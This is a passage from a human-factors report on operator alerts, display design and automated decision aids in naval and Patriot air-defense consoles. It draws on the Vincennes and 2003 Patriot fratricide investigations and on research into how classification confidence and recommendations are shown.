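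## Visual and auditory alerts

Unlike dimming or a change list, an alert interrupts the operator. Obermayer and Nugent (2000), in *Human-Computer Interaction for Alert Warning and Attention Allocation Systems*, define an alert as any message an operator needs to notice for present or future tasks. Their guidelines were for the Multi-Modal Watchstation, an experimental Navy console for ships with much smaller crews. They warn that someone who returns to a checklist after an interruption may skip or repeat a step.

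### From trigger to clearance

The computer compares each track or piece of equipment with stored conditions, issues an alert message when one of them is met, and gives the message a priority. Brock, Ballas and McFarlane (2005), in *Encoding Urgency in Legacy Audio Alerting Systems*, describe a Navy console that ranked its messages numerically but had only two buzzer patterns. The buzzer sounded for an eighth of a second for most messages, and continuously for the most urgent ones until the operator opened the message. Some operators reportedly cut the buzzer's wires.

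An alert's form and position should depend on its priority. Obermayer and Nugent proposed five levels. At the lowest, an icon appears on a tab and stays there until the operator looks at it. The middle levels add a low-urgency sound or a flashing menu bar. At the highest, an urgent sound accompanies a window in the middle of the screen, and the operator can do nothing else until they respond. The designs had not been tested extensively. In air defense, a blocking window could cover the track whose altitude the operator needs to check before responding.

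Acknowledging an alert shows that somebody noticed it, but not that they understood it or dealt with the cause. Under *MIL-STD-411F*, an American standard for aircraft alerts, the sound stops within ten seconds even if nobody responds, but the master warning light stays on until a crew member cancels it or the problem ends. The system then resets so that a new problem can set it off. Obermayer and Nugent would also let operators postpone less urgent alerts, but the system would raise the urgency if they waited too long.

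### The alert rules on the Vincennes

The Vincennes had four active alert rules on 3 July 1988:

| Alert | Track that should trigger it |
|---|---|
| Air warning 1 | Inbound aircraft 45 to 55 miles away, at up to 90,000 feet |
| Air warning 2 | Inbound aircraft 15 to 30 miles away |
| Surface warning 1 | Inbound vessel 15 to 25 miles away, on course to pass within 4 miles |
| Surface warning 2 | Inbound vessel 5 to 15 miles away, on course to pass within 2 miles |

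Flight 655 seems to have met both air rules. The radar first detected it 47 miles away, flying almost straight toward the ship, and it later took about two and a half minutes to close from 30 miles to 15. Yet US Department of Defense investigators found that no target triggered the alert rules during the engagement, and they did not explain why. The rules may have had further conditions that the published version omits, such as a minimum speed or a particular identity category. The gunboats probably triggered no surface alerts because they had come within about 4 miles, closer than either surface rule covered.

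An alert would probably not have helped much. Seven operators had already hooked the airliner within a minute of its detection, so "inbound aircraft, 30 miles" would have given them no new information. They might even have taken it as further evidence of an attack, although any airliner on the same route would have triggered it. A message such as "TN 4131, 29 miles, 7,000 feet and climbing, Mode III only" would have been more useful because it included evidence against an attack.

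Range bands also make it hard to decide when an alert should clear. If air warning 1 cleared as soon as its conditions were no longer met, it would disappear when an approaching aircraft reached 44 miles. Flight 655 would then have flown for about three minutes before reaching the next band. A better rule would keep the alert active until the aircraft turned away or an operator dealt with it.

### The "SELECT WEAPON" messages

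After the AAWC pressed "ASSIGN" to begin the authorization, a "SELECT WEAPON" message appeared. The investigators call this a "tutorial message", but the coordinator learned little from it. The coordinator then made five wrong presses, "ASSIGN" once and "ENGAGE" four times, and the same message reappeared after each one. It changed to "ORDER SENT" only when the coordinator pressed "STANDARD MISSILE".

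The message gave the missing step but not the button to complete it. "ENGAGE" was an understandable response from someone who already knew which missile the ship would use. The text never changed, so it also didn't show the coordinator what was wrong with the last press.

A better prompt would have read "TN 4131: no weapon selected. Press STANDARD MISSILE", with that button lit. After a wrong press, it could have added "ENGAGE not accepted yet". The MSS, who kept requesting a fire-control radar in the meantime, also needed a message, such as "Waiting for AAWC to select weapon", to know whom to call.

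Confusion over the prompt gave Flight 655 almost no protection, since the coordinator found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. Even if a clearer prompt would have helped the crew shoot down the airliner faster, the same confusion would have been just as likely to delay a shot at a real missile. If a ship needs a pause before firing, the console should show evidence about the target during that pause.

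The prompt could have included that evidence, as in "STANDARD MISSILE at TN 4131: 12,400 feet, climbing". The coordinator was looking at the prompts in the last minute, when others were reporting a descent. But an officer under enough pressure to misread two words five times might not have taken in a longer line. The investigators recommended strengthening the coordinator's position in the CIC organization, which could have put a more practiced person at the console but would not have made the message clearer.

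### How urgent a sound seems

Hellier and Edworthy, in *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*, argue that a warning should sound as urgent as the situation it announces. Designers therefore need to know how much each change to a sound affects its perceived urgency. Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), in *Improving auditory warning design*, measured this using Stevens's power law:

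perceived urgency = k × (parameter)^m

The parameter is something measurable, such as the number of pulses per second. The constant *k* sets the scale and cancels out when comparing two versions of a sound. The exponent *m* shows how strongly urgency responds. If *m* is 1, doubling the parameter doubles the urgency. Brock and colleagues give the exponents for speed and repetition and report that these were the largest in the study, so the exponent for pitch must have been lower:

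| Parameter | Exponent *m* | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to double urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the pulses | 1.35 | 2.5 times as urgent | 1.7 times |
| Number of repetitions | 0.502 | 1.4 times as urgent | 4 times |
| Pitch | Below 0.502 | Less than 1.4 times as urgent | More than 4 times |

If an alert has two pulses per second, raising the speed to 3.3 pulses per second should make it seem twice as urgent, because (3.3 ÷ 2)^1.35 is about 2. Using repetition alone, the designer would have to play the pattern four times as many times, making the alert about four times as long. Speed is therefore usually the better choice when an operator has only seconds to react.

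The formula is less reliable when several parameters change together. Hellier and colleagues made 27 sounds by combining three levels each of speed, repetition and pitch, with each step chosen to raise urgency by 30%. The predicted order was close to the order listeners gave, but pitch affected their judgments much more than speed or repetition did, so a designer who relied on the exponents alone would have underestimated its effect.

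In *Perception of urgency and alarm design*, Drake, Rivenez and colleagues found that acoustic properties played an important role in how urgent artificial alarms seemed, but they could not confirm this for real alarms. People may judge a familiar alarm by what it usually means. Drake and colleagues also note that these properties seemed less effective when listeners had a heavy workload, which is when a CIC crew would depend on them most.

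Brock and colleagues had to apply this research to the Navy's old buzzer, which they could only switch on and off. They composed five patterns, from nine quick pulses in about a second and a half to two slow ones in just under a second, and asked ten laboratory staff to rank them by urgency. The average ranking closely matched the prediction, with a correlation of 0.9, but individual listeners agreed only weakly with one another (0.27 on a scale from 0, no agreement, to 1, complete agreement). Two crew members could therefore hear different levels of urgency in the same pattern until they learned what each one meant.

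### Color, flashing, size and position

Visual alerts commonly use yellow for a problem and red for a more serious one. *Usability Testing of System Status Displays for Army Missile Defense* (Perrin, Ford and Steinberg, 1997) describes this scheme for the radar of THAAD, an Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. When a component developed a fault, the icon beside its name changed color, and the soldier could select the icon for details. The designers colored an icon instead of the background behind the name because changing the background can make text hard to read.

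On a tactical map, red already means hostile and yellow means unknown. If a red box marks a friendly jet whose IFF has failed, an officer glancing at the map might mistake the jet for a hostile track. Alerts about equipment should therefore appear outside the map or use a shape that no track symbol uses.

On Canada's Halifax-class frigates, visual alerts appeared as flashing text at the bottom of one screen, and operators could easily ignore them. Crebolder and Beardsall (2008), in *Investigating Visual Alerting in Maritime Command and Control*, compared a flashing border around the screen with a steady bar at the side, so they could not separate the effect of flashing from that of shape. But Nakashima and Crébolder, in *Evaluation of Audio and Visual Alerts During a Divided Attention Task*, report that across the Canadian experiments people noticed steady alerts faster than flashing ones,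 and red bars faster than red borders. Flashing alerts may take longer to notice because they are invisible for part of each cycle, so a quick glance can miss them.

The results for borders also suggest that size alone does not make an alert quick to notice, since people noticed a bar sooner than a border surrounding the whole screen. Position had a clearer effect. People noticed alerts faster when they appeared on all three of an operator's screens than on only one.

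The Army's THAAD research also examined what information to display most prominently in a window. For *Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense*, Markert, Knapp and Reynolds (1996) gave soldiers and design engineers ten items of information from the queue of incoming missiles and 20 seconds to mark the three most useful and three least useful. When the scenario involved new intelligence about the threat, at least 60% of the soldiers chose the missile's threat priority, which the engineers tended to rank among the least useful. The engineers chose the time left until the last possible launch, which the soldiers ranked low.

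The groups were small, but the disagreement is a good reason not to let engineers alone decide what comes first in an alert. The soldiers' choices also changed with the task. No item reached 60% among the soldiers in both this scenario and routine monitoring, so a fixed layout would probably suit one task better than the other.

Soldiers' preferences may not be a reliable guide either. In Perrin and colleagues' test of five status icons, 15 soldiers responded fastest to a horizontal traffic light, although they liked traffic lights least. The result is only suggestive, because a difference this large would appear about one time in nine even if the icons were equally good.

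### Sounds, voices and direction

Operators can hear an alert while looking away from the display, but it competes with other sounds in the room. On the Halifax-class frigates, operators listened to two voice channels over headsets and to people speaking nearby. The same tone announced every alert, and it sounded so often that operators tended to turn it off.

Nakashima and Crébolder tested 16 people who classified ships on three screens and pressed a key whenever an alert appeared. In recorded operations-room noise, they took 689 milliseconds to respond to a tone, 589 to a red bar and 611 to both together. In quiet, they took 633 milliseconds with the tone and 575 with both. Adding the tone to the bar did not reliably change response times in either condition.

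A missile flying at 550 knots covers less than 100 feet in a tenth of a second, so these differences hardly matter in themselves. Whether people notice an alert at all matters more, and participants missed only one in the whole experiment. But an alert came about every 12 seconds, and their task kept them looking at the screens. The results are weak evidence of how well people would notice a rare alert, or one that came while they were turned away talking to someone. In those cases, the tone could be the only part of the alert they notice.

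A warning should be 15 to 25 decibels above its masked threshold, the quietest level at which a listener can detect it over the background noise, so that it is audible without startling people or drowning out speech. Nakashima and Crébolder cite this guideline from Roy Patterson's 1982 work on auditory warnings. Most of the noise in the frigate's operations room was below 1,000 hertz. Nakashima and Crébolder's 1,000-hertz tone, at 75 decibels, was 21 decibels above the noise around that frequency.

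Raising the volume helps less with spoken alerts, because a listener can hear two voices clearly and still follow only one. Obermayer and Nugent note that operators often can't tell spoken alerts from other voice traffic. In the Government of Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit*, researcher Robert Arrabito describes a study in which listeners responded better to a male voice when other people were talking in the background, but he warns against generalizing from it. A distinctive tone before the words, with the same message on the screen, would be safer on a busy net like the Vincennes's net 15.

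Another approach is to make each sound seem to come from a particular direction. Brock, Ballas and colleagues (2004), in *The Design of Mixed-Use, Virtual Auditory Displays*, tested this on a simulated Navy watchstation. Eighteen people tracked an aircraft with a joystick on one screen while classifying possible threats on another, about 90 degrees to the left. A siren, propeller noise or truck horn announced each threat through headphones. With these sounds, people made decisions 17 to 20% faster, tracked the aircraft more accurately, and turned their heads about 300 times per exercise instead of about 410.

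There was no reliable difference between sounds that matched each threat's position and sounds that all came from the center of the threat screen. The study did not test sounds without a direction, so much of the benefit may have come simply from hearing that a threat needed attention.

A second alert, a bell that rose in pitch as tracking got worse, did not improve tracking and may have harmed it. The bell also seemed to come from the same area as some of the threat sounds. When the bell and threat sounds were used together, the gain in decision speed fell to about 14%. Alerts that are clear alone can interfere with each other, so designers need to test them together.

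### When every alert is urgent

Matching an alarm's sound to the danger it signals is difficult. Arrabito, Mondor and Kent, in *Perceived Urgency of Non-Verbal Auditory Alarms in the CH146 Griffon Helicopter*, asked 25 pilots and 50 other people to rate the urgency of five of the Canadian helicopter's alarms by sound alone. The warning that the helicopter had dropped below a set altitude sounded no more urgent than the signal for an encrypted radio message, and both ranked below the signal for an ordinary incoming call.

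Arrabito and colleagues also found no reliable correlation between the pilots' urgency ratings of each sound and their rankings of the event it signals. They calculated the correlation separately for each alarm, so it shows whether pilots who found a sound more urgent also ranked its cause higher, but does not directly compare the order of the five sounds with the order of the five dangers. The altitude alarm is clearer evidence of a mismatch between sound and danger.

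Even well-matched alarms fail if too many of them have top priority. Banbury (2003) attributes the continuing growth of auditory warnings to designers' "better safe than sorry" approach. Each designer has a reason to make one more event urgent, but the operator has to deal with all the resulting alarms. The FAA (2013), the American aviation regulator, warns that a cockpit can have too many sounds even when each one follows the designer's rules.

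Rules like those on the Vincennes would quickly produce this problem in a missile raid. Forty inbound missiles would trigger 80 alerts as they crossed the two air bands. An operator who needed three seconds to acknowledge each alert would spend four minutes on them. At 550 knots, the missiles would fly from 55 miles to 15 in about four minutes and 20 seconds, leaving the operator almost no time for anything else.

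Obermayer and Nugent recommend sending alerts only to people who need them and having the system order or suppress competing messages. On the frigates, every alert went to every operator. Sending each one to a single operator would reduce the noise, but that person might be busy or misunderstand it. An alert that could decide an engagement should therefore go to a second person if the first does not respond within a few seconds.

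## What Patriot consoles showed before the 2003 shootdowns

Before both fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crews' consoles displayed an incoming missile that did not exist. The track in March was a British Tornado, and the track in April was an American F/A-18 or, by one account, did not correspond to any real object. The public accounts explain the rules behind these labels better than they describe the screens, so any reconstruction of what the operators saw has gaps.

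### From flight path to missile symbol

Patriot's computer compares a track's speed, altitude and direction with stored criteria for different threats. A ballistic missile follows a high arc toward a predictable point, while an anti-radiation missile (ARM) flies toward a radar. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its Tornado inquiry, says the system also took a missing IFF reply into account, but does not give the thresholds for speed or angle of descent.

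Once the Patriot computer classified a track as an anti-radiation missile, the crew had little reason to ask whose it was, because no friendly unit had a reason to fire one at a Patriot battery. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) lists six identities: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. An aircraft could have any of them.

Operators saw the result as a symbol on the round map, and the system ranked the target among others for engagement. The same missile symbol meant that the system recommended firing in semi-automatic mode and that it was about to fire in automatic mode.

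### The consoles and their tables

According to the 1987 manual, the battalion's command post, called the information and coordination central (ICC), had two consoles like those in a battery's control station. A panel between them showed the status of each battery.

The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that during heavy fighting, both soldiers in a battery used the same display and confirmed targets together. This lets each soldier catch the other's mistakes, but a wrong label appears on both screens and looks equally convincing to both.

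Bertuccelli's course presentation, which is partly conjecture, also describes a status panel showing the defense condition, attack warnings and weapon control status. He suspects that the panel added to the crew's fear. A crew that has just read an attack warning will probably believe a missile symbol more readily, regardless of the evidence for it.

Crews entered data through numbered forms called tabs. The 1987 manual mentions one for IFF codes and several for communications settings. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, writes that a battery crew could use such tabs to enter IFF codes by hand and to narrow the criteria for classifying a track as an ARM. The crew could therefore change the rules that determined a track's symbol, but only in a form separate from the map where the symbol appeared. None of these accounts establishes whether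 an operator who hooked a track could see which criteria it had met, or by how much.

### The Tornado classified as an anti-radiation missile

At 0248 local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend, from 23,000 feet according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. A Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the aircraft was 25 kilometers from the battery, whose crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The battery had intercepted an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, so its crew had recent evidence that Patriot's warnings could be real.

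Patriot's criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile (ARM) covered weapons from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The symbol on the screen indicated an ARM coming directly toward the battery. The system challenged the track by IFF, received no reply, and the crew fired. The Ministry of Defence board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

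The missing IFF reply may have counted twice, because it was one of the characteristics the computer used to recognize a hostile missile and the crew could also have taken it as separate confirmation of the label. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which would explain the lack of a reply both times. If the console had listed "no IFF reply" among the reasons for the label, the crew could have seen that the missing reply was not separate evidence.

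The table shows what else could have counted against the label:

| Evidence | Was it available to the crew? |
|---|---|
| Speed, altitude and course | Yes, but they fit the broad criteria |
| The aircraft's flight before the descent | One step away, if the crew called up the flight history |
| The other Tornado of the pair | Unclear; the British summary does not mention whether the crew saw it |
| A reply in Mode I, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used | No; the battery had not loaded the codes |
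| The battalion's wider air picture | No; the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |

The flight history was probably the best evidence available to the crew. An aircraft that has cruised at 23,000 feet for several minutes looks different from a newly launched missile. But the computer had already classified this track, so the crew had less reason to call up its history than they would have had for an unknown track.

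The Cove, an Australian Army website, asks how a system that measures speed, range, altitude and angle of descent could mistake one of a pair of aircraft for a missile. Flying in a pair is limited evidence of being an aircraft, since an enemy can fire two missiles together. The angle of descent could also have been misleading. An object at 17,938 feet and 25 kilometers from the battery has to descend at about 12 degrees to hit it. A jet flying at 450 knots would lose about 9,700 feet a minute at that angle, which is steep but possible for a Tornado. Unlike a missile, though, the jet would have to level off before reaching the ground.

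The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The symbol showed the computer's latest classification, but a crew looking only at the symbol could not tell whether that classification was two seconds or two minutes old. A timer beside it, such as "ARM for 12 seconds", would have shown them.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute to decide, and The Cove gives three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. Hawley (2007), an Army engineering psychologist, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, but in a passage about ballistic missiles, which leave less time. The Ministry of Defence's figure is the most credible, because its board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British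 and American witnesses.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. A missile flying at 1,500 knots would cover the 25 kilometers in about 32 seconds, while an aircraft at 450 knots would need almost two minutes. But an anti-radiation missile (ARM) targets the radar, and according to the 1987 manual nobody sits in the radar during operation. Instead of firing, the operators could have switched off the radar's transmitter from their control station, although this would have left the troops they were protecting without cover, and some ARMs continue toward the last known source of the signal. The British summary does not discuss whether the crew considered switching it off.

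The missing Mode I codes may have mattered less than they seem to. The board called them a contributory factor, and McCarthy writes that Mode I would have served as a second check. But a transponder power failure would probably have disabled Mode I as well, so the codes would have helped only if the fault had affected the encrypted mode alone.

The missing link to the battalion was more serious. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter from when the Army was introducing the newer PAC-3 missile, explains that a battery could use only Patriot's internal data link, and that links to other services went through the battalion. Without the battalion, this battery could not see the shared tracks. It had a voice relay through a neighboring battery, which McCarthy considers too slow for an apparent missile attack. The board thought a wider picture would have made the crew more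 likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

### The F/A-18 and the false ballistic missile

Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, and on 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes the official account of the F/A-18's loss by US Central Command, which ran the war:

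1. A Patriot battery identified the F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and notified the ICC.
2. The ICC designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile, and judged that it was heading for the battery itself and the unit it was defending.
4. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the ICC ordered a launch.

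Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each shot, so batteries kept their launchers in standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April the system falsely reported a ballistic missile, an error that Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the ICC ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker detected the F/A-18 while searching for the missile.

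The two accounts imply that the screens showed different things. In Central Command's version, the missile track followed a real jet, whose speed should have cast doubt on the missile label. In Hawley's, the track showed an object that was not there, and the F/A-18 could have appeared elsewhere on the map, perhaps with the right label. Hawley's 2007 paper describes the jet simply as misclassified, so his writings do not settle the matter. Central Command did not explain how operators mistook the radar profile of an airplane for that of a faster missile, according to The Washington Post, but interference would help explain it.

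Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, saw false ballistic missiles on the screen. Some "didn't exist at all in time and space", he writes in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), and others were really American aircraft. Bertuccelli traces concern about such "ghost" targets to 1991 and writes that simulators did not prepare crews for the problem.

For a ballistic missile, the console also displayed an impact ellipse, the area where the computer expected the missile to land. Bertuccelli lists checking the ellipse as one of the officer's tasks. If the second battery's ellipse covered its own position, a false track would have looked like a missile headed for the crew. The ellipse would not have been independent evidence, because the computer calculated it from the same track.

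The second battery's report was also not fully independent, because both batteries used Patriot radars and software and may have suffered from the same interference. A launch warning from another kind of sensor would have been better confirmation. Bertuccelli writes that radar aircraft and other sources generally contributed to detecting launches, but the press accounts of Central Command's summary do not mention such a warning in this case. A display that named the sources, such as "two Patriot radars, no outside launch warning", would have shown operators that only Patriot radars had reported the missile.

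In Hawley's account, the decisive omission concerned the launchers rather than the target, because the tactical director either did not know or did not remember what "ready" would do in automatic mode. The ICC had a status panel for its batteries, but the published accounts do not specify whether it showed each battery's engagement mode in 2003. Even if it did, the director would have had to combine the mode with the launcher status to predict that a missile would launch. The console could have combined them in a warning such as "READY will fire at this track".

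An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch but failed to do so. Hawley dismisses this as hindsight, and Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody. No public description of that evidence is available, so it is impossible to judge whether it was on the director's screen.

### Display design against rules and training

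The British board listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, and console layout was not among them. The factors were the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, Patriot's IFF procedures, the aircraft's IFF, its route, and the instructions for aircrew flying without IFF.

The criteria and the IFF fault seem most likely to have been decisive. Tighter criteria could have kept the missile label off the screen, and the board found that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the shootdown. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at an ARM in self-defense, so a wrong classification changed what the operators were permitted to do as well as what they believed. US Central Command's investigators similarly found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according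 to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Training made the operators less likely to question the label. The British board found that the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognizing false alarms. Hawley writes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach operator training. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could.

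Hawley's research also contains the best argument against blaming the layout. The Army's early human-factors reviews of Patriot concentrated on controls, display features and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires. They missed the larger change in the operators' work, from running the system to supervising a computer that ran it. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley concludes that the trouble lay more in how the whole chain of command worked than in the design of individual pieces of equipment.

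A review can find every symbol legible and still miss that the screen gives operators no good way to question what a symbol shows. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized Patriot's displays along with its software, procedures and operating philosophy, McCarthy reports. Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defense branch, complained that operators showed a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays presented. That could be a failure of training or of display design, and his remark doesn't distinguish between the two.

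Coalition aircraft made so many flights that even rare errors were serious. American Patriot units made 11 engagements, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. McCarthy gives the number of coalition flights as 41,000, so the fatal error rate was about one in 20,000 flights. Yet these errors made up 18% of the engagements because real missiles were so scarce. If one flight in 4,500 had been falsely labeled a missile, false labels would have been as common as real missiles. An operator could have seen the system work correctly for days and still have had good reason to doubt its next missile warning.

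Bertuccelli notes, however, that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot at an aircraft would kill fewer than ten. This supports firing on fairly weak evidence when a ballistic missile may be heading for a crowded area. The argument applies less well to the Tornado, because the supposed anti-radiation missile was heading for a radar.

If Hawley is right, the design of the controls contributed directly to the F/A-18 shootdown, because an order to get ready also fired a missile. But if the ICC deliberately ordered a launch, as Central Command says, a clearer control would have changed little, and the crews needed better evidence about the track.

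### Later changes to the consoles

After the war the Army added a control called Weapon Safe. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, it has the same effect as putting launchers in standby, but operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. The control separates preparing to fire from firing, which would have addressed the mistake in Hawley's account of the F/A-18. It would not have saved the Tornado if, as the British summary suggests, the crew had already decided to fire.

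The Army also changed its training. Hawley writes that trainees now learn to query the system to confirm or disprove its classifications. The Air Force had meanwhile taken away Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defense, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

The Army also tested a larger change, which moved the engagement decision from the two-person shelter to a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post. Hawley compares this center to the CIC of an Aegis cruiser. It would give more people a view of the battle, but only if they could combine their information in time. In the 2006 test, dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks, lost network connections and simulated fratricides were still frequent. Hawley also considered the test crews poorly trained, so the results cannot show how well the center would work with a capable crew.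 The Vincennes and the Gettysburg both had a full CIC, which is a reason not to expect too much from the larger room alone.

Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, later worked on the screens. Mönch's *2018 AUSA Global Force Symposium & Exposition End-of-Day Report* (2018) describes a "dashboard" of critical information, a Google-like search function, and a map covering a much larger area. The company expected to deliver the first version in about 2020. A wider map would help a crew see where an aircraft had come from if the battery was connected to the units supplying the tracks. A search function requires the operator to know what to look for, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no obvious reason to look for evidence that the track they took for a missile was an airplane.

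Hawley's 2007 paper also mentions a planned successor, an integrated battle command system, which the Army has since developed as IBCS. IBCS links radars and launchers that used to belong to separate systems. With such a connection, the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado could have compared Patriot's label with another radar's track. The console would still have to show when the connection was missing, and whether two matching labels came from separate measurements or the same one.

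## Formats for showing a machine's classification, confidence and recommendation

The missile symbol on a Patriot console in 2003 showed the computer's classification but not how well the track fitted the criteria, and in semi-automatic mode it also meant that the system advised firing. A rule-based aid, which compares tracks with stored criteria, could show these things separately, as in this invented example:

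| What the aid shows | Question it answers | Invented track |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What has the system measured? | 500 knots, 3,000 feet and descending, no IFF reply |
| Classification | What is the object? | Missile |
| Confidence | How likely is each possibility? | Missile 55%, friendly aircraft 40%, other 5% |
| Recommendation | What should the crew do? | Fire |

Researchers describe differences in what a decision aid tells its user as degrees of automation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an alarm that names a specific situation has a higher degree of automation than a general alarm, and a system that also advises a response has an even higher one.

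A recommendation depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, which the other three items do not show. If waiting is not an option, firing at the invented track is the better choice when

0.55 × harm from a missed missile > 0.40 × harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft.

That is true if a missed missile would be at least 0.73 times as bad as the wrong shot. A captain whose ship has no other defense might reasonably use a different ratio than a captain with three escorts nearby. An aid that displays only "FIRE" applies a ratio that somebody chose in advance and that the captain can't see.

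### One track shown three ways

A label that reads only "MISSILE" shows the operator which classification the system ranks highest, but it looks the same whether the system's confidence is 99% or 55%.

"MISSILE 55%" also shows that the label has a 45% chance of being wrong, but not what else the object might be. A mistaken shot at falling debris would waste an interceptor, while one at a friendly aircraft could kill its crew. The ranked list shows that a friendly aircraft is the main alternative here, so the operator knows to ask the carrier whether one of its jets is in that position.

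Even the list does not show the assumptions behind its numbers. Suppose the aid assumed that only 2% of friendly aircraft fail to show an IFF reply, but a fault on the ship is hiding the replies of half of them. A missing reply is then 25 times as likely for a friendly aircraft as the aid assumed. The weight for a friendly aircraft rises from 40 to 1,000, compared with 55 for a missile and 5 for anything else, so the chance of a friendly aircraft is about 94%. Firing would make sense only if failing to fire at a missile were at least 18 times as bad as firing by mistake.

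Nobody will do this calculation during an attack, but an operator who sees "no IFF reply" in the list of evidence and knows that IFF is down can at least distrust the 55%. Without the list, the operator could count the missing reply twice, as the crew that shot down the Tornado may have done, and raise the apparent chance of a missile from 55% to 90%.

The percentages also combine different kinds of doubt. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, separates four:

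- **Uncertainty:** the evidence about an object is imprecise.
- **Ambiguity:** the evidence may belong to a different object, like the military IFF code on the Vincennes.
- **Conflict:** sources disagree about the same object.
- **Ignorance:** the object may be something that is not on the system's list of possibilities.

A confidence split of 55 to 40 between two classifications could come from one imprecise radar measurement or from two precise sources that contradict each other. An operator should get a better measurement if the radar measurement is imprecise, and check whether the system has mixed up two tracks if the sources conflict. A short reason beside the figures, such as "sources disagree", would help the operator more than more precise figures.

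A confidence percentage is meaningful only if it matches how often the classification is correct, so about 55 of every 100 tracks marked "missile 55%" should turn out to be missiles. A rule-based aid may instead produce a score, such as the percentage of criteria a track meets, which is not a probability. Checking the figure requires many tracks whose true identity was later established, which is difficult because real missiles are rare.

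### Status against recommendation

Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave each participant in an aircraft identification task status information about the aircraft, a recommendation, or both. The type of help made little difference when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance fell least among participants who had only status information.

Pilots showed a similar pattern in a flight simulator. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots equally among a status display, a command display and no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, particularly with the command display. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require nearly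 opposite responses, so a pilot who follows the wrong command may make the problem worse.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that the harm from an aid's errors also depends on how often the aid is right. Their participants matched weapons to targets in a simulated command center, and reliable help shortened their decision times. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only organized information. At 60% reliability, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. People may follow advice more readily from an aid that is usually right, which would make its occasional errors harder to catch.

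Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and found the same trade-off more generally. More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, especially once the automation moved from analyzing information to selecting actions.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people in a simulated control task had a lower workload and understood the situation better when the computer selected among the options, though overall performance improved only slightly. People and computers generating options together did worse than either did alone, which is a reason to be careful about asking an operator to add possibilities to a machine's list during an engagement.

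A recommendation can speed up a correct response, but it also makes it easier to act on a wrong classification. If the aid mistakes a jet for a missile, an operator who sees only the classification still has to decide whether to fire, and may notice something odd while deciding. An operator who sees "FIRE" can respond without considering what the object is.

Status displays lose some of this advantage when the rules tie an action to a classification. For the crew that shot down the Tornado, the anti-radiation missile label was almost a recommendation to fire, so removing the word "FIRE" from such a console would change little. The crew would need to see the evidence behind the label, which the Navy's TADMUS program had already displayed in a separate panel in the 1990s.

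### Blurred icons, digits and shapes

Confidence does not have to appear as a number. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested icons for hostile and friendly radar contacts that were degraded or blended to show doubt. In their first study, participants could sort and rank the icons in five such sets by how uncertain they looked. The researchers then chose three sets for a task in which participants had to identify contacts on a simulated radar screen as hostile or friendly. They compared three displays:

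- degraded icons with probabilities
- clear icons with probabilities
- degraded icons alone

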